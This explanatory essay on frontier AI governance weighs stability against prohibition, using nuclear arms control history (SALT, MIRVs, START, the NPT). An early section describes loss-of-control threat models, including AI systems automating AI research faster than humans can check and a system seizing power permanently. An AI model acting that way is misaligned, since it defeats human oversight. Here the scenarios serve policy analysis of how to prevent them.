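# Stability or prohibition as the aim of frontier AI governance

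## The two aims and the dangers they address

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, agreements and threats with which governments and companies try to limit the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work to surpass them. Much of the debate concerns a further step, superintelligence, or ASI for short, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (In 2026 the US government began to use "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI, which is a different thing.)

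Proposals for governing frontier AI differ in their aims. Some seek stability management, which assumes that several states or companies will hold dangerous capabilities and is designed so that none of them gains by attacking or racing ahead. Others seek prohibition, under which nobody may develop the dangerous capability, either for a set time or permanently. Strategists and diplomats faced the same choice over nuclear weapons, and people on both sides of the AI debate draw on that history.

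### Arms control and disarmament

Disarmament, the older of the two nuclear aims, means reducing a class of weapons in order to eliminate it. Governments once endorsed it in sweeping terms. The United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961), which the American and Soviet ambassadors submitted together that September, called for every country to disband its armed forces, end military spending, and destroy all its nuclear, chemical and bacteriological weapons along with the means of delivering them. States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order, and would supply troops to a UN peace force. Disarmament would proceed in stages, each with a time limit, and no stage could give any country a military advantage. Inspectors could go anywhere, and no government could veto a visit.

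None of this happened, and Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, had expected little even on the eve of the announcement. He told the White House by telephone that the text was "not a disarmament agreement or plan" but a set of principles for later talks, according to a note to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*.

In the same year Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. Michael Krepon quotes their definition of arms control in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) and calls it the most widely used. Schelling and Halperin observed that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides have reasons to avoid a war that neither wants, to make war less destructive if it comes, and to hold down the costs and risks of competing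 in arms. In their view, these shared interests are the three purposes of arms control.

Having fewer weapons is not one of the three. *The Future of Arms Control*, a journal article also from 1961, allows that the level of armament may not fall at all. Schelling had already drawn the contrast with disarmament in a 1960 essay, *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, later reprinted in the journal *Daedalus* (Schelling, 2005). He observed that most people thought of disarmament as progress toward a single end point, a world with no arms or almost none, whereas measures against surprise attack were instead meant to keep each side's nuclear striking power safe and might even cost more money than they saved.

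Two states that both prefer peace could still go to war if each had missiles that the other could destroy on the ground. Whoever fired first would gain a great deal, so each government would have to consider that the other might be about to fire, and that the other had the same worry. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even a peaceful state might then rationally attack, because it expects to be attacked if it doesn't. First-strike stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even in a crisis. The remedy is to give both sides weapons that would survive an attack, which means each side should want the other's weapons to survive as well as its own.

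Aiming for stability leads to some odd preferences. Both sides welcome a missile submarine that nobody can find, but not a very accurate missile, because it can hit other missiles. Schelling noted that weapons useful only for harming civilians have a certain virtue on this view, and he compared the standoff to an exchange of hostages. He also warned that such judgments go out of date. A satellite that warns of an attack one year may help a surprise attacker find targets the next. This is a weakness of stability management for any technology that changes quickly, since somebody has to keep reassessing which capabilities are stabilizing.

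Many writers use "arms control" more loosely. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to any agreement between states to control the research, production or use of a weapon, which covers both the ban on anti-personnel landmines and ceilings on missile numbers. That definition does not distinguish between keeping a weapon and abolishing it. The narrower sense is more useful here, in which arms control means agreed limits that make rival arsenals less likely to lead to war, without necessarily removing them.

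*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) traces disagreement about the aim of arms control to rival theories of what causes war. People who blame arms industries and military cultures want to dismantle them, and so favor disarmament. Those who blame weapons that give the attacker an advantage favor stability. A third group blames aggressive states, and would use agreements to keep such states weaker than their neighbors. Disarmers will often accept a partial treaty as one step in a longer program, whereas advocates of stability tend to see a good treaty as a permanent fix and later revision as a mistake.

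The historical evidence is inconclusive. Disarmament talks between the world wars did not prevent the second one, and the long peace between the superpowers coincided with enormous arsenals. Disarmers reply that the interwar talks never went far enough to test the idea, and that nobody should rely on deterrence when a single failure would be so terrible. In practice, governments have mixed the two aims. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole category of weapon, but it covered only land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and applied to only two countries. Many disarmers still praised it as a good first step.

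### Three dangers from advanced AI

AI is a general-purpose technology, unlike a nuclear warhead, which inspectors can count. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Anyone proposing a prohibition therefore has to say which part of AI it would cover, and that choice depends on which danger they have in mind.

One danger is that a rival deliberately uses AI to dominate or attack. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that could locate nuclear submarines, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's power and water systems. They worry more about a state that alone possesses superintelligence. It could speed up every later military invention and might be able to dictate terms to everyone else.

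Another danger is misuse by smaller actors. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and the fear is that a similar group could now get what it lacks from an AI system and use it to make a weapon that spreads by itself.

The remaining danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several routes to it. Companies and armies might gradually hand over decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back. Someone might deliberately release a capable system, though that case belongs with misuse because a person has chosen it. Or AI systems might take over AI research and improve their successors faster than anyone could check the work. To illustrate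 this last route, they imagine 10,000 copies of a capable AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The numbers are hypothetical, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a full-speed attempt to automate AI research with existing safeguards would end in loss of control.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rank this danger above the others in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think humanity could probably survive a war or an attack involving AI, terrible as either would be, but might not survive a system able to take power from people permanently. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes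 to outperform humans at every task. Such figures record opinion and don't measure the risk directly, but they show that the worry is common among people who build these systems.

### What a threat can restrain

Deterrence influences a party's decision by warning that a certain act will bring a certain harm. The warning succeeds if the party believes it, has something to lose, and is able to refrain from the act. A government considering an attack with AI fits this description well enough. It has cities, armed forces and data centers within a rival's reach.

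Hendrycks and colleagues regard terrorists as too unpredictable to be deterred by threats alone. The researchers would therefore restrict what such groups can obtain, including advanced chips, the files that contain a trained model, and access to a model's more dangerous abilities.

Loss of control is a different kind of problem because no one chooses it. A laboratory that loses control of its system would suffer along with everyone else, so a rival's threat of punishment adds little to the penalty. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. A foreign threat can affect only the last of these, the decision to hold the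 model back.

Although nobody chooses an accident, a threat can still influence the decision to run a project that risks one. Without such pressure, that decision may be a bad one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that officials in a close race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, put the highest tolerable risk at three in a million. A balance of power that punished only the hostile use of AI would not deter officials from risking a loss of control.

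Nuclear strategists knew a milder form of this problem. Jervis distinguishes wars that begin because a threat was too weak from wars that begin through fear or error, and he notes that the cures can conflict, since the first calls for resolve and the second for reassurance. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy came to worry more about human error than about the intentions of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. The loss of an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba finally persuaded him that the crisis could not go on. A local Soviet officer had ordered the shot against Moscow's wishes. Even in that case a person gave the order, and a warhead stays inert until somebody launches it. With superintelligence, the fear is that building and running it may be enough to cause disaster.

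Stability can also help prevent accidents, but only indirectly. Rivals who do not expect to attack one another have less reason to hurry, and may use the extra time to test their systems. Other measures are still needed to address the dangers of the systems themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a similar division in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which studies AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to outsiders how their owners have used them. They propose limits on who gets the chips to address malicious use, safety rules for training and testing to address loss of control, and guarantees about the balance of power and each state's sovereignty to support strategic stability.

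### Telling the aims apart

There are four main kinds of proposal for governing frontier AI. The first is deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) support this approach, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The second is a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, support this. The third, favored by other researchers, is a single international developer under joint control, similar to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The fourth is pacing, which means slowing frontier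 progress by agreement without stopping it. Amodei (2026) supports pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman support it in the form of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

An arrangement aims at stability if it leaves the dangerous capability in existence but balanced, and at prohibition if it prevents the capability. Cold War arms control left thousands of warheads in existence, which the 1961 principles would have removed if anyone had carried them out. Among the AI proposals, the halt plainly aims at prohibition. A single international developer would prevent the capability everywhere except within its own project, where it might well emerge.

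Pacing is harder to classify. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens it to slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver ought to stop. On that reading, pacing delays a capability but does not prevent it. A ceiling, by contrast, forbids everything above it while it is in force. But Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports Altman as saying that his proposed ceiling can rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grow.

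Under MAIM, the aim is stability for today's frontier systems and prohibition for superintelligence. Existing systems would stay in several hands, in rough balance, but any state trying to build a superintelligence would expect sabotage. MAIM borrows the language of nuclear deterrence and describes a stable standoff between rivals. But the nuclear powers threatened each other over the use of weapons they already had, while under MAIM the threat is against building the system at all. If that threat held, it would in effect ban superintelligence without a treaty.

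The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also resembles the standoff in being backed by force, since its members would disrupt forbidden projects if sanctions and other pressure failed. The clearest difference is how long the two schemes are supposed to last. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend their standoff to persist for decades, and hope states will use it to build up inspection and trust. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place for as long as it takes to make superintelligence safe, and accept that this could mean decades.

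## US-Soviet arms control: keeping both sides vulnerable

Cold War arms control is the longest test of stability management so far. Starting in 1969, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on weapons that neither meant to give up. In 1972 they agreed, in effect, to leave their own populations exposed to each other's missiles. Later treaties abolished some weapons and cut others, but the last limits expired in February 2026.

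### How vulnerability became a goal

American officials did not initially want a balance. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history of the first arms talks, reports that Richard Nixon remembered a ten-to-one advantage over the Soviet Union at the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet Union built missiles rapidly after the crisis, and by the early 1970s the two countries had reached strategic parity. *SALT II*, a Pentagon history from the OSD Historical Office, explains that parity means either side could suffer a devastating first strike and still have enough weapons left to do unacceptable damage in return. It doesn't require both sides to have the same number of weapons.

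Strategists call that remaining force a second-strike capability. If both sides have a secure one, the result is first-strike stability. But the threat of retaliation works only if it can reach the other side's cities, so both governments can feel safe from surprise attack only if both populations remain vulnerable.

This is why strategists came to distrust missile defenses, even though such defenses cannot attack anyone. A defense that could not stop thousands of warheads might stop the few that an enemy could still launch after a first strike destroyed most of its force. The country facing such a defense would therefore worry about such a strike, and would probably build more missiles to overwhelm the interceptors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) gives this buildup as a main reason for limiting defenses.

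The United States first proposed strict limits on missile defenses in 1967, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, found the idea strange at first because he thought weapons for protecting people could not be driving the arms race. Five years later, his government signed a treaty based on the idea.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained the doctrine to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 1972. Kieninger quotes him as saying that each country's power to destroy the other had created "a sort of interdependence for survival". Additional weapons no longer brought more usable political strength. Kissinger warned that it would be extremely dangerous for either side to seek a decisive advantage, whether by making a first strike worthwhile or by building a defense that could weaken retaliation.

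### Why multiple warheads upset the balance

Missiles with several warheads threatened to give an advantage to whichever side struck first. Early missiles carried only one warhead, but in 1968 the United States began testing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send each of its warheads to a different target.

An example with made-up numbers shows why this mattered. Each side has 100 missiles in underground silos, and a warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it attacks. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to fire all 100 to destroy about 80 of the other side's missiles. It then has none left, while the other side still has about 20 to retaliate with.

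With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using only 20 missiles. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The attack destroys about 96 missiles, and the attacker still has 80 of its own.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 100 | 20 |
| Warheads sent at each silo | 1 | 2 |
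| Missiles destroyed, on average | 80 | 96 |
| Missiles left (attacker / victim) | 0 / 20 | 80 / 4 |
| Warheads left (attacker / victim) | 0 / 20 | 800 / 40 |

The two sides have identical forces in both cases, so equal numbers do not guarantee stability. In the second case, the side that fires first ends up with 800 warheads against 40, and the side that waits may be the one left with 40. Each government knows that the other can make the same calculation. A missile defense would make things worse, since 100 interceptors would be of little use against 1,000 warheads but might stop many of the remaining 40.

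Accuracy matters as much as the number of warheads. If a missile aims each of its warheads at a different silo, the average number of enemy missiles it destroys is the number of warheads multiplied by each warhead's chance of success. With single-warhead missiles, an attacker cannot destroy more missiles than it uses, however accurate they are. A missile with ten warheads, each with a 0.8 chance of success, destroys eight on average. If that chance were 0.1, it would destroy only one.

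The Poseidon, an American submarine missile, was of this less threatening kind. It carried multiple warheads, but James Schlesinger, the defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, complained that they were too weak and inaccurate to destroy a Soviet silo. He told Kissinger that the missile was "not a very good weapon", though by Schelling's reasoning its weakness was an advantage.

Land-based missiles with MIRVs had the opposite qualities. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser whom Kieninger quotes, called such a missile "a good killer, but not a good survivor". That concern persists. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that one missile can now threaten as many as ten silos. Leaders in a crisis may therefore feel pressure to launch before they lose their best weapons.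 Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them American or Russian, are on high alert, which both governments have long justified by citing the danger of a sudden attack on their missiles.

The silo example leaves out submarines, and American officials disagreed about how much they mattered. By the early 1970s the Pentagon feared for Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, because the Soviet Union was developing large and increasingly accurate missiles that could carry many warheads. Analysts on the National Security Council staff thought colleagues had exaggerated the danger. They argued that even if a Soviet strike could destroy every Minuteman, the submarines would survive and the Soviet leaders would know it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought such a strike would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force, which owned the missiles, also considered the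 threat grossly exaggerated.

Officials in the defense secretary's office replied that having surviving forces was not enough. Without Minuteman, they argued, a president could no longer hit the remaining Soviet silos and could retaliate only against cities. The Soviets would then destroy American cities, so a president might decide not to retaliate at all. The two sides disagreed about whether a threat to commit national suicide is believable, and counting warheads could not settle that. The submarines still gave the United States a far better second strike than the four surviving missiles in the example.

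### The agreements of 1972

On May 26, 1972, in Moscow, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, barred each side from building a missile defense for its whole territory (text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972). Each could have 100 interceptors around its capital and another 100 around one field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept one at a missile field.

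The treaty also closed off some ways around the limit. Neither country could develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, and neither could build a launcher that fired several interceptors at once. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other side's means of verification or to hide forbidden work from them.

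The other document, the *Interim Agreement* (1972; Federation of American Scientists copy), froze offensive missile launchers for five years. Neither country could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972, which left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with up to 1,618. The ceilings for submarine missiles were 710 and 950. American negotiators accepted the lower numbers because their missiles were more accurate and carried more warheads.

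A launcher is easy to see from a satellite but reveals little about what a missile can do. The agreement did not limit accuracy or the number of warheads per missile, and it expressly allowed both sides to modernize. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* lists other weapons that remained unlimited: bombers, short- and medium-range missiles, and battlefield nuclear weapons. The two sides also failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, although they promised not to increase their silos' dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent.

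### The race moves to warheads

In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and later the chief SALT negotiator, argued for banning MIRVs. He warned that if a treaty left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels" and might fool yourself that you had achieved something. That summer the House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments held hearings on multiple warheads. Its report discussed a moratorium, how a country might cheat on one, and the "point of no return" after which it would be too late.

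But Nixon and Kissinger wanted an American advantage. The Vietnam War had left Americans reluctant to fund an expensive missile race, which gave Nixon a reason to seek limits on launchers. He also hoped that MIRVs would restore some of the lost American superiority. At the same Senate briefing where he spoke of interdependence, Kissinger said that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. In a letter that June, his deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote that the United States had about 5,900 warheads on 1,710 missiles, against 3,700 on the Soviet side.

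The advantage was short-lived, because the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were larger than American ones, so each could eventually carry more warheads. The 1972 launcher ceilings, which had looked generous to the Soviet Union when they were set, now looked dangerous. Some American intelligence projections put the Soviet land-based force at as many as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s.

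The next round of talks set a ceiling that allowed the United States to enlarge its force. In 1972 Kissinger and his advisers had examined three possible limits on each side's missiles and bombers: the American level of 2,200, the Soviet level of 2,500, and a much lower one of about 1,500. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev settled on 2,400, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). These limits became the framework for SALT II, which President Jimmy Carter signed in 1979 but the Senate never approved.

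Historians and campaigners judge SALT differently. Kieninger concludes that the 1972 agreement spurred the arms race, and the Pentagon history likewise finds that it made the competition worse. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), by the AI-risk campaign group ControlAI, instead credits SALT with helping to slow the race and building trust through verification. Both accounts are partly right. The agreement stopped the rapid increase in Soviet launchers and established that the superpowers could check each other's compliance, but the number of warheads kept rising, and it is warheads that do the damage. The United States had tested the MIRV before the talks began, but SALT gave both militaries a reason to put as many warheads as possible on every launcher they could keep.

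The same problem arises with proposals to limit AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing operations used to train an AI system. He expects progress to continue under such a cap because developers could still improve their training data and algorithms. Inspectors would find these permitted improvements harder to observe than a new data center, much as Cold War satellites could count silos more easily than the warheads inside missiles.

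### Treaties that cut weapons

By the late 1980s the superpowers had begun to remove weapons as well as cap them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 2,692 land-based missiles by mid-1991 and let each other's inspectors into the sites. The missiles were destabilizing because those in Europe could reach their targets within minutes, leaving leaders very little time to decide whether a warning was real.

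The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, followed in 1991. Unlike SALT I, it limited warheads as well as launchers, allowing each side 6,000 warheads and 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Its counting rules credited bombers with fewer weapons than they could carry. The treaty also halved the Soviet force of heavy missiles, which had most worried American planners.

START II, which the two presidents signed in January 1993, addressed the silo problem by banning multiple warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. In the example, the ban would have moved both sides from the right-hand column of the table back to the left, but the treaty never entered into force. New START, signed in 2010, set a lower ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads but let each side decide how to distribute them, so multiple warheads on land-based missiles remained legal.

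### Did the treaties cause the fall?

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* that the world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986. The latest count, for January 2026, is 12,187, about 83 percent lower. Around 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. The United States and Russia still hold about 86 percent of the total.

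Supporters of arms control say that the treaties, including those that cut nothing, made later reductions possible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, for example, argues that the ABM Treaty helped create the conditions for them. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a country that does not have to overwhelm a missile defense can manage with fewer missiles. Negotiators also spent two decades learning how to define, count and verify weapons, and START relied on that experience.

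Kristensen and colleagues are more skeptical, writing that government officials often credit current or recent agreements for warhead reductions that overwhelmingly took place in the 1990s. In that decade, after the Soviet Union collapsed, neither side had much use for tens of thousands of warheads. But START was also in force for much of the decade, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the treaty or the Soviet collapse caused the reductions.

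The treaties' requirements are a better guide. INF covered missiles, and START covered deployed long-range forces. Neither required either side to dismantle warheads, or covered the thousands of short-range nuclear weapons that both armies had stationed in the field. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew most of those in the autumn of 1991 through parallel announcements, without a treaty. The American stockpile had been shrinking since it peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, five years before SALT I.

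The end of the Cold War therefore probably explains most of the fall in arsenals. The treaties made the cuts in long-range weapons more orderly, easier to trust and harder for either side to reverse. The INF Treaty is the best evidence that an agreement could do more, since it abolished a class of missile while the Soviet Union still existed, though by then Gorbachev was already seeking better relations. During the 1970s, when the rivalry was still intense, arms control only capped launchers while the arsenals grew.

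The downward trend is now starting to reverse. Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, though part of the change reflects a new assessment of Russian forces. The total inventory still fell, but only because the United States and Russia were dismantling old weapons, and new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled. The end of New START cannot explain these figures, because they predate it.

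### How the treaties ended

The ABM Treaty had no expiry date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush wanted defenses against smaller states that might acquire a few long-range missiles. He gave notice on December 13, 2001, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, and the United States left the following June. Within days, workers broke ground in Alaska on a missile defense site that the treaty would have forbidden.

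Russia responded to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty by declaring that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. START II had already stalled, but the two treaties were linked because Russian leaders did not want to give up their most powerful missiles while the United States was free to build defenses. Their concern has outlasted both treaties. In May 2026, China and Russia warned that Golden Dome, the multilayered missile defense that President Trump has ordered, would have "serious negative consequences for international security", the South China Morning Post reported.

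Exit clauses of this kind are common. Finke examined a range of agreements, including the ABM Treaty and START, and found that none specified the conditions for completing its work. They mainly cover what happens if a country wants to leave before the goal has been reached.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Russia has since produced the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that can carry at least six warheads, nuclear or conventional. It fired a conventional version at Ukraine in November 2024 and has deployed the missile to Belarus, according to Kristensen and Korda.

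New START was the last agreement to end. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*), and the treaty expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep observing the main limits. Washington declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, an August 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. In August, when that period would have run out, Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue at all.

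Either country could now expand its deployed force without building more warheads. Kristensen and colleagues count about 1,930 American warheads in reserve, along with 810 Russian ones for long-range forces. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026) reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, accuses Washington of letting the treaty lapse so that it could put stored warheads back on missiles. He concedes that the United States has not officially announced an increase, and as a Russian official he has good reason to blame Washington.

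No agreement with numerical limits has replaced New START. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps toward limits in the summit declaration, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had set no timetable.

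A new treaty would have to deal with three unequal arsenals. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. This gives China less reason to accept limits, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen, but Trump told an interviewer the same day that the Chinese wanted him to give up 2,000 weapons in return for stopping their buildup. He said this would be hard for him to do.

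## Did arms control make nuclear weapons permanent?

With New START gone, the most important nuclear treaty still in force is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Critics complain that arms control made nuclear weapons permanent through entrenchment, in which an arrangement meant to manage a danger makes its removal less likely. The NPT is the best test of this complaint because it includes a commitment on disarmament, which can be compared with what the nuclear powers have done.

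### The bargain of 1968

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts five members as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before January 1967: the United States, Russia (in place of the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass the weapons on. All other members promise never to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear plants. In exchange, these members keep their right to civilian nuclear technology and receive a commitment on disarmament in Article VI.

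The United States and the Soviet Union, which co-chaired the negotiations in Geneva, did not at first want that article. In *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, the political scientist Kjølv Egeland (2021) writes that they accepted it only after several governments made clear they would not join a treaty that gave them second-class status forever.

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits each party to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament under international control. It requires states to negotiate but sets no deadline for destroying warheads, and "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race. The duty falls on every member, including those without nuclear weapons, and the mention of general disarmament lets a nuclear-armed government argue that it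 should give up its warheads only when all states give up their conventional weapons too. In 1996 the International Court of Justice took a stricter view, advising that states must conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as pursue them.

The non-nuclear states complain that they gave up something definite in return for a vague promise. Inspectors can check whether a country is making bomb material, but they can't check whether the nuclear powers are pursuing disarmament in good faith. South Africa dismantled a small arsenal before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, while the five recognized powers have all kept theirs. The total number of warheads has fallen a long way since 1986, but Egeland points out that all nine nuclear-armed states are renewing their arsenals. He adds that after fifty years none of the usual "practical steps" toward abolition was complete.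 These steps include bringing a test ban into force, ending the production of bomb material, and promising not to use nuclear weapons first.

Many leaders of non-nuclear states doubted the disarmament promise from the start, and experts in the 1970s expected the treaty to fall apart if the nuclear powers did not keep it. To explain why it survived, Egeland draws partly on Richard Butler, a former Australian ambassador for disarmament, who warned that several other countries would start weapons programs if the nuclear powers admitted that they had no intention of giving up their weapons. On this view, even a promise that few people believe can sustain an unequal arrangement, because everyone fears what would happen without it.

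### The extension of 1995

The NPT took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

A series of fixed terms would have regularly allowed the non-nuclear states to withhold renewal if they were dissatisfied with what the nuclear powers had done about Article VI. They gave this up in return for political commitments, including one to complete a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Diplomats finished it on time, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force.

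It is less clear how much leverage the non-nuclear states lost. Most of them benefit when their neighbors stay non-nuclear, so they would have harmed themselves by carrying out a threat to let the treaty lapse. Fixed terms have other drawbacks too. Finke, who weighs the same choice for AI agreements, warns that an expiry date gives interested groups an occasion to concentrate their lobbying.

### Four routes to entrenchment

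The NPT grants nobody a right to keep nuclear weapons, but its definition of a nuclear-weapon state has had some of the effect of such a right. Egeland finds that officials and analysts routinely call the five states that meet it "official", "legal" or "legitimate" nuclear powers. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and joined the treaty in 1992 with its arsenal intact. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by disarming, and it has never joined. Legal recognition helps make the five states' position seem normal. Ritchie's *A Hegemonic Nuclear Order* analyzes the arrangement using the political theorist Robert Cox's idea that a dominant group keeps its position partly by getting others to accept it as normal.

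Jonathan Schell, an American writer and longtime advocate of abolition, thought that recognition would have the opposite result. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay in 2000, he argued that the great powers could not keep their own bombs and also persuade other countries to do without. Every arsenal, he wrote, had frightened or tempted some other country into building one, and the world would soon have to choose between abolition and uncontrolled spread. Since then, only North Korea has joined the nuclear-armed states. Egeland notes that eight of the ten countries that ever built a nuclear device had done so by the end of the 1970s, and he rejects the idea that the NPT is always about to collapse. He thinks that idea harms disarmament because it implies that every country naturally wants the bomb. Schell's forecast has so far been wrong, but this makes the charge of entrenchment more serious, because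 a stable arrangement lets governments put off the choice that an unstable one would have forced on them.

Ratifying arms control treaties can also help make nuclear weapons permanent. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a minority of senators who value these weapons can ask for something in return. To win Republican votes for New START in 2010, President Obama's administration promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The Senate approved the treaty that December by 71 votes to 26.

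The promise was real, but its effect is hard to measure. Many of the plants were decades old, and most American officials meant to keep a nuclear force with or without New START. George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, four retired statesmen who had been calling for a world without nuclear weapons since 2007, also wanted the government to invest in a modernized weapons infrastructure. Congress can also have this influence without a treaty. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, repeatedly requested more nuclear weapons than he thought necessary because he believed Congress would not take a smaller request seriously. New START probably made the spending easier to pass, but it did not create the demand for it.

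Some of the resistance to disarmament comes from institutions. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system in which technology and social organization depend on each other. Dismantling warheads would leave much of that system in place, so lasting disarmament would also mean "unmaking" the rest.

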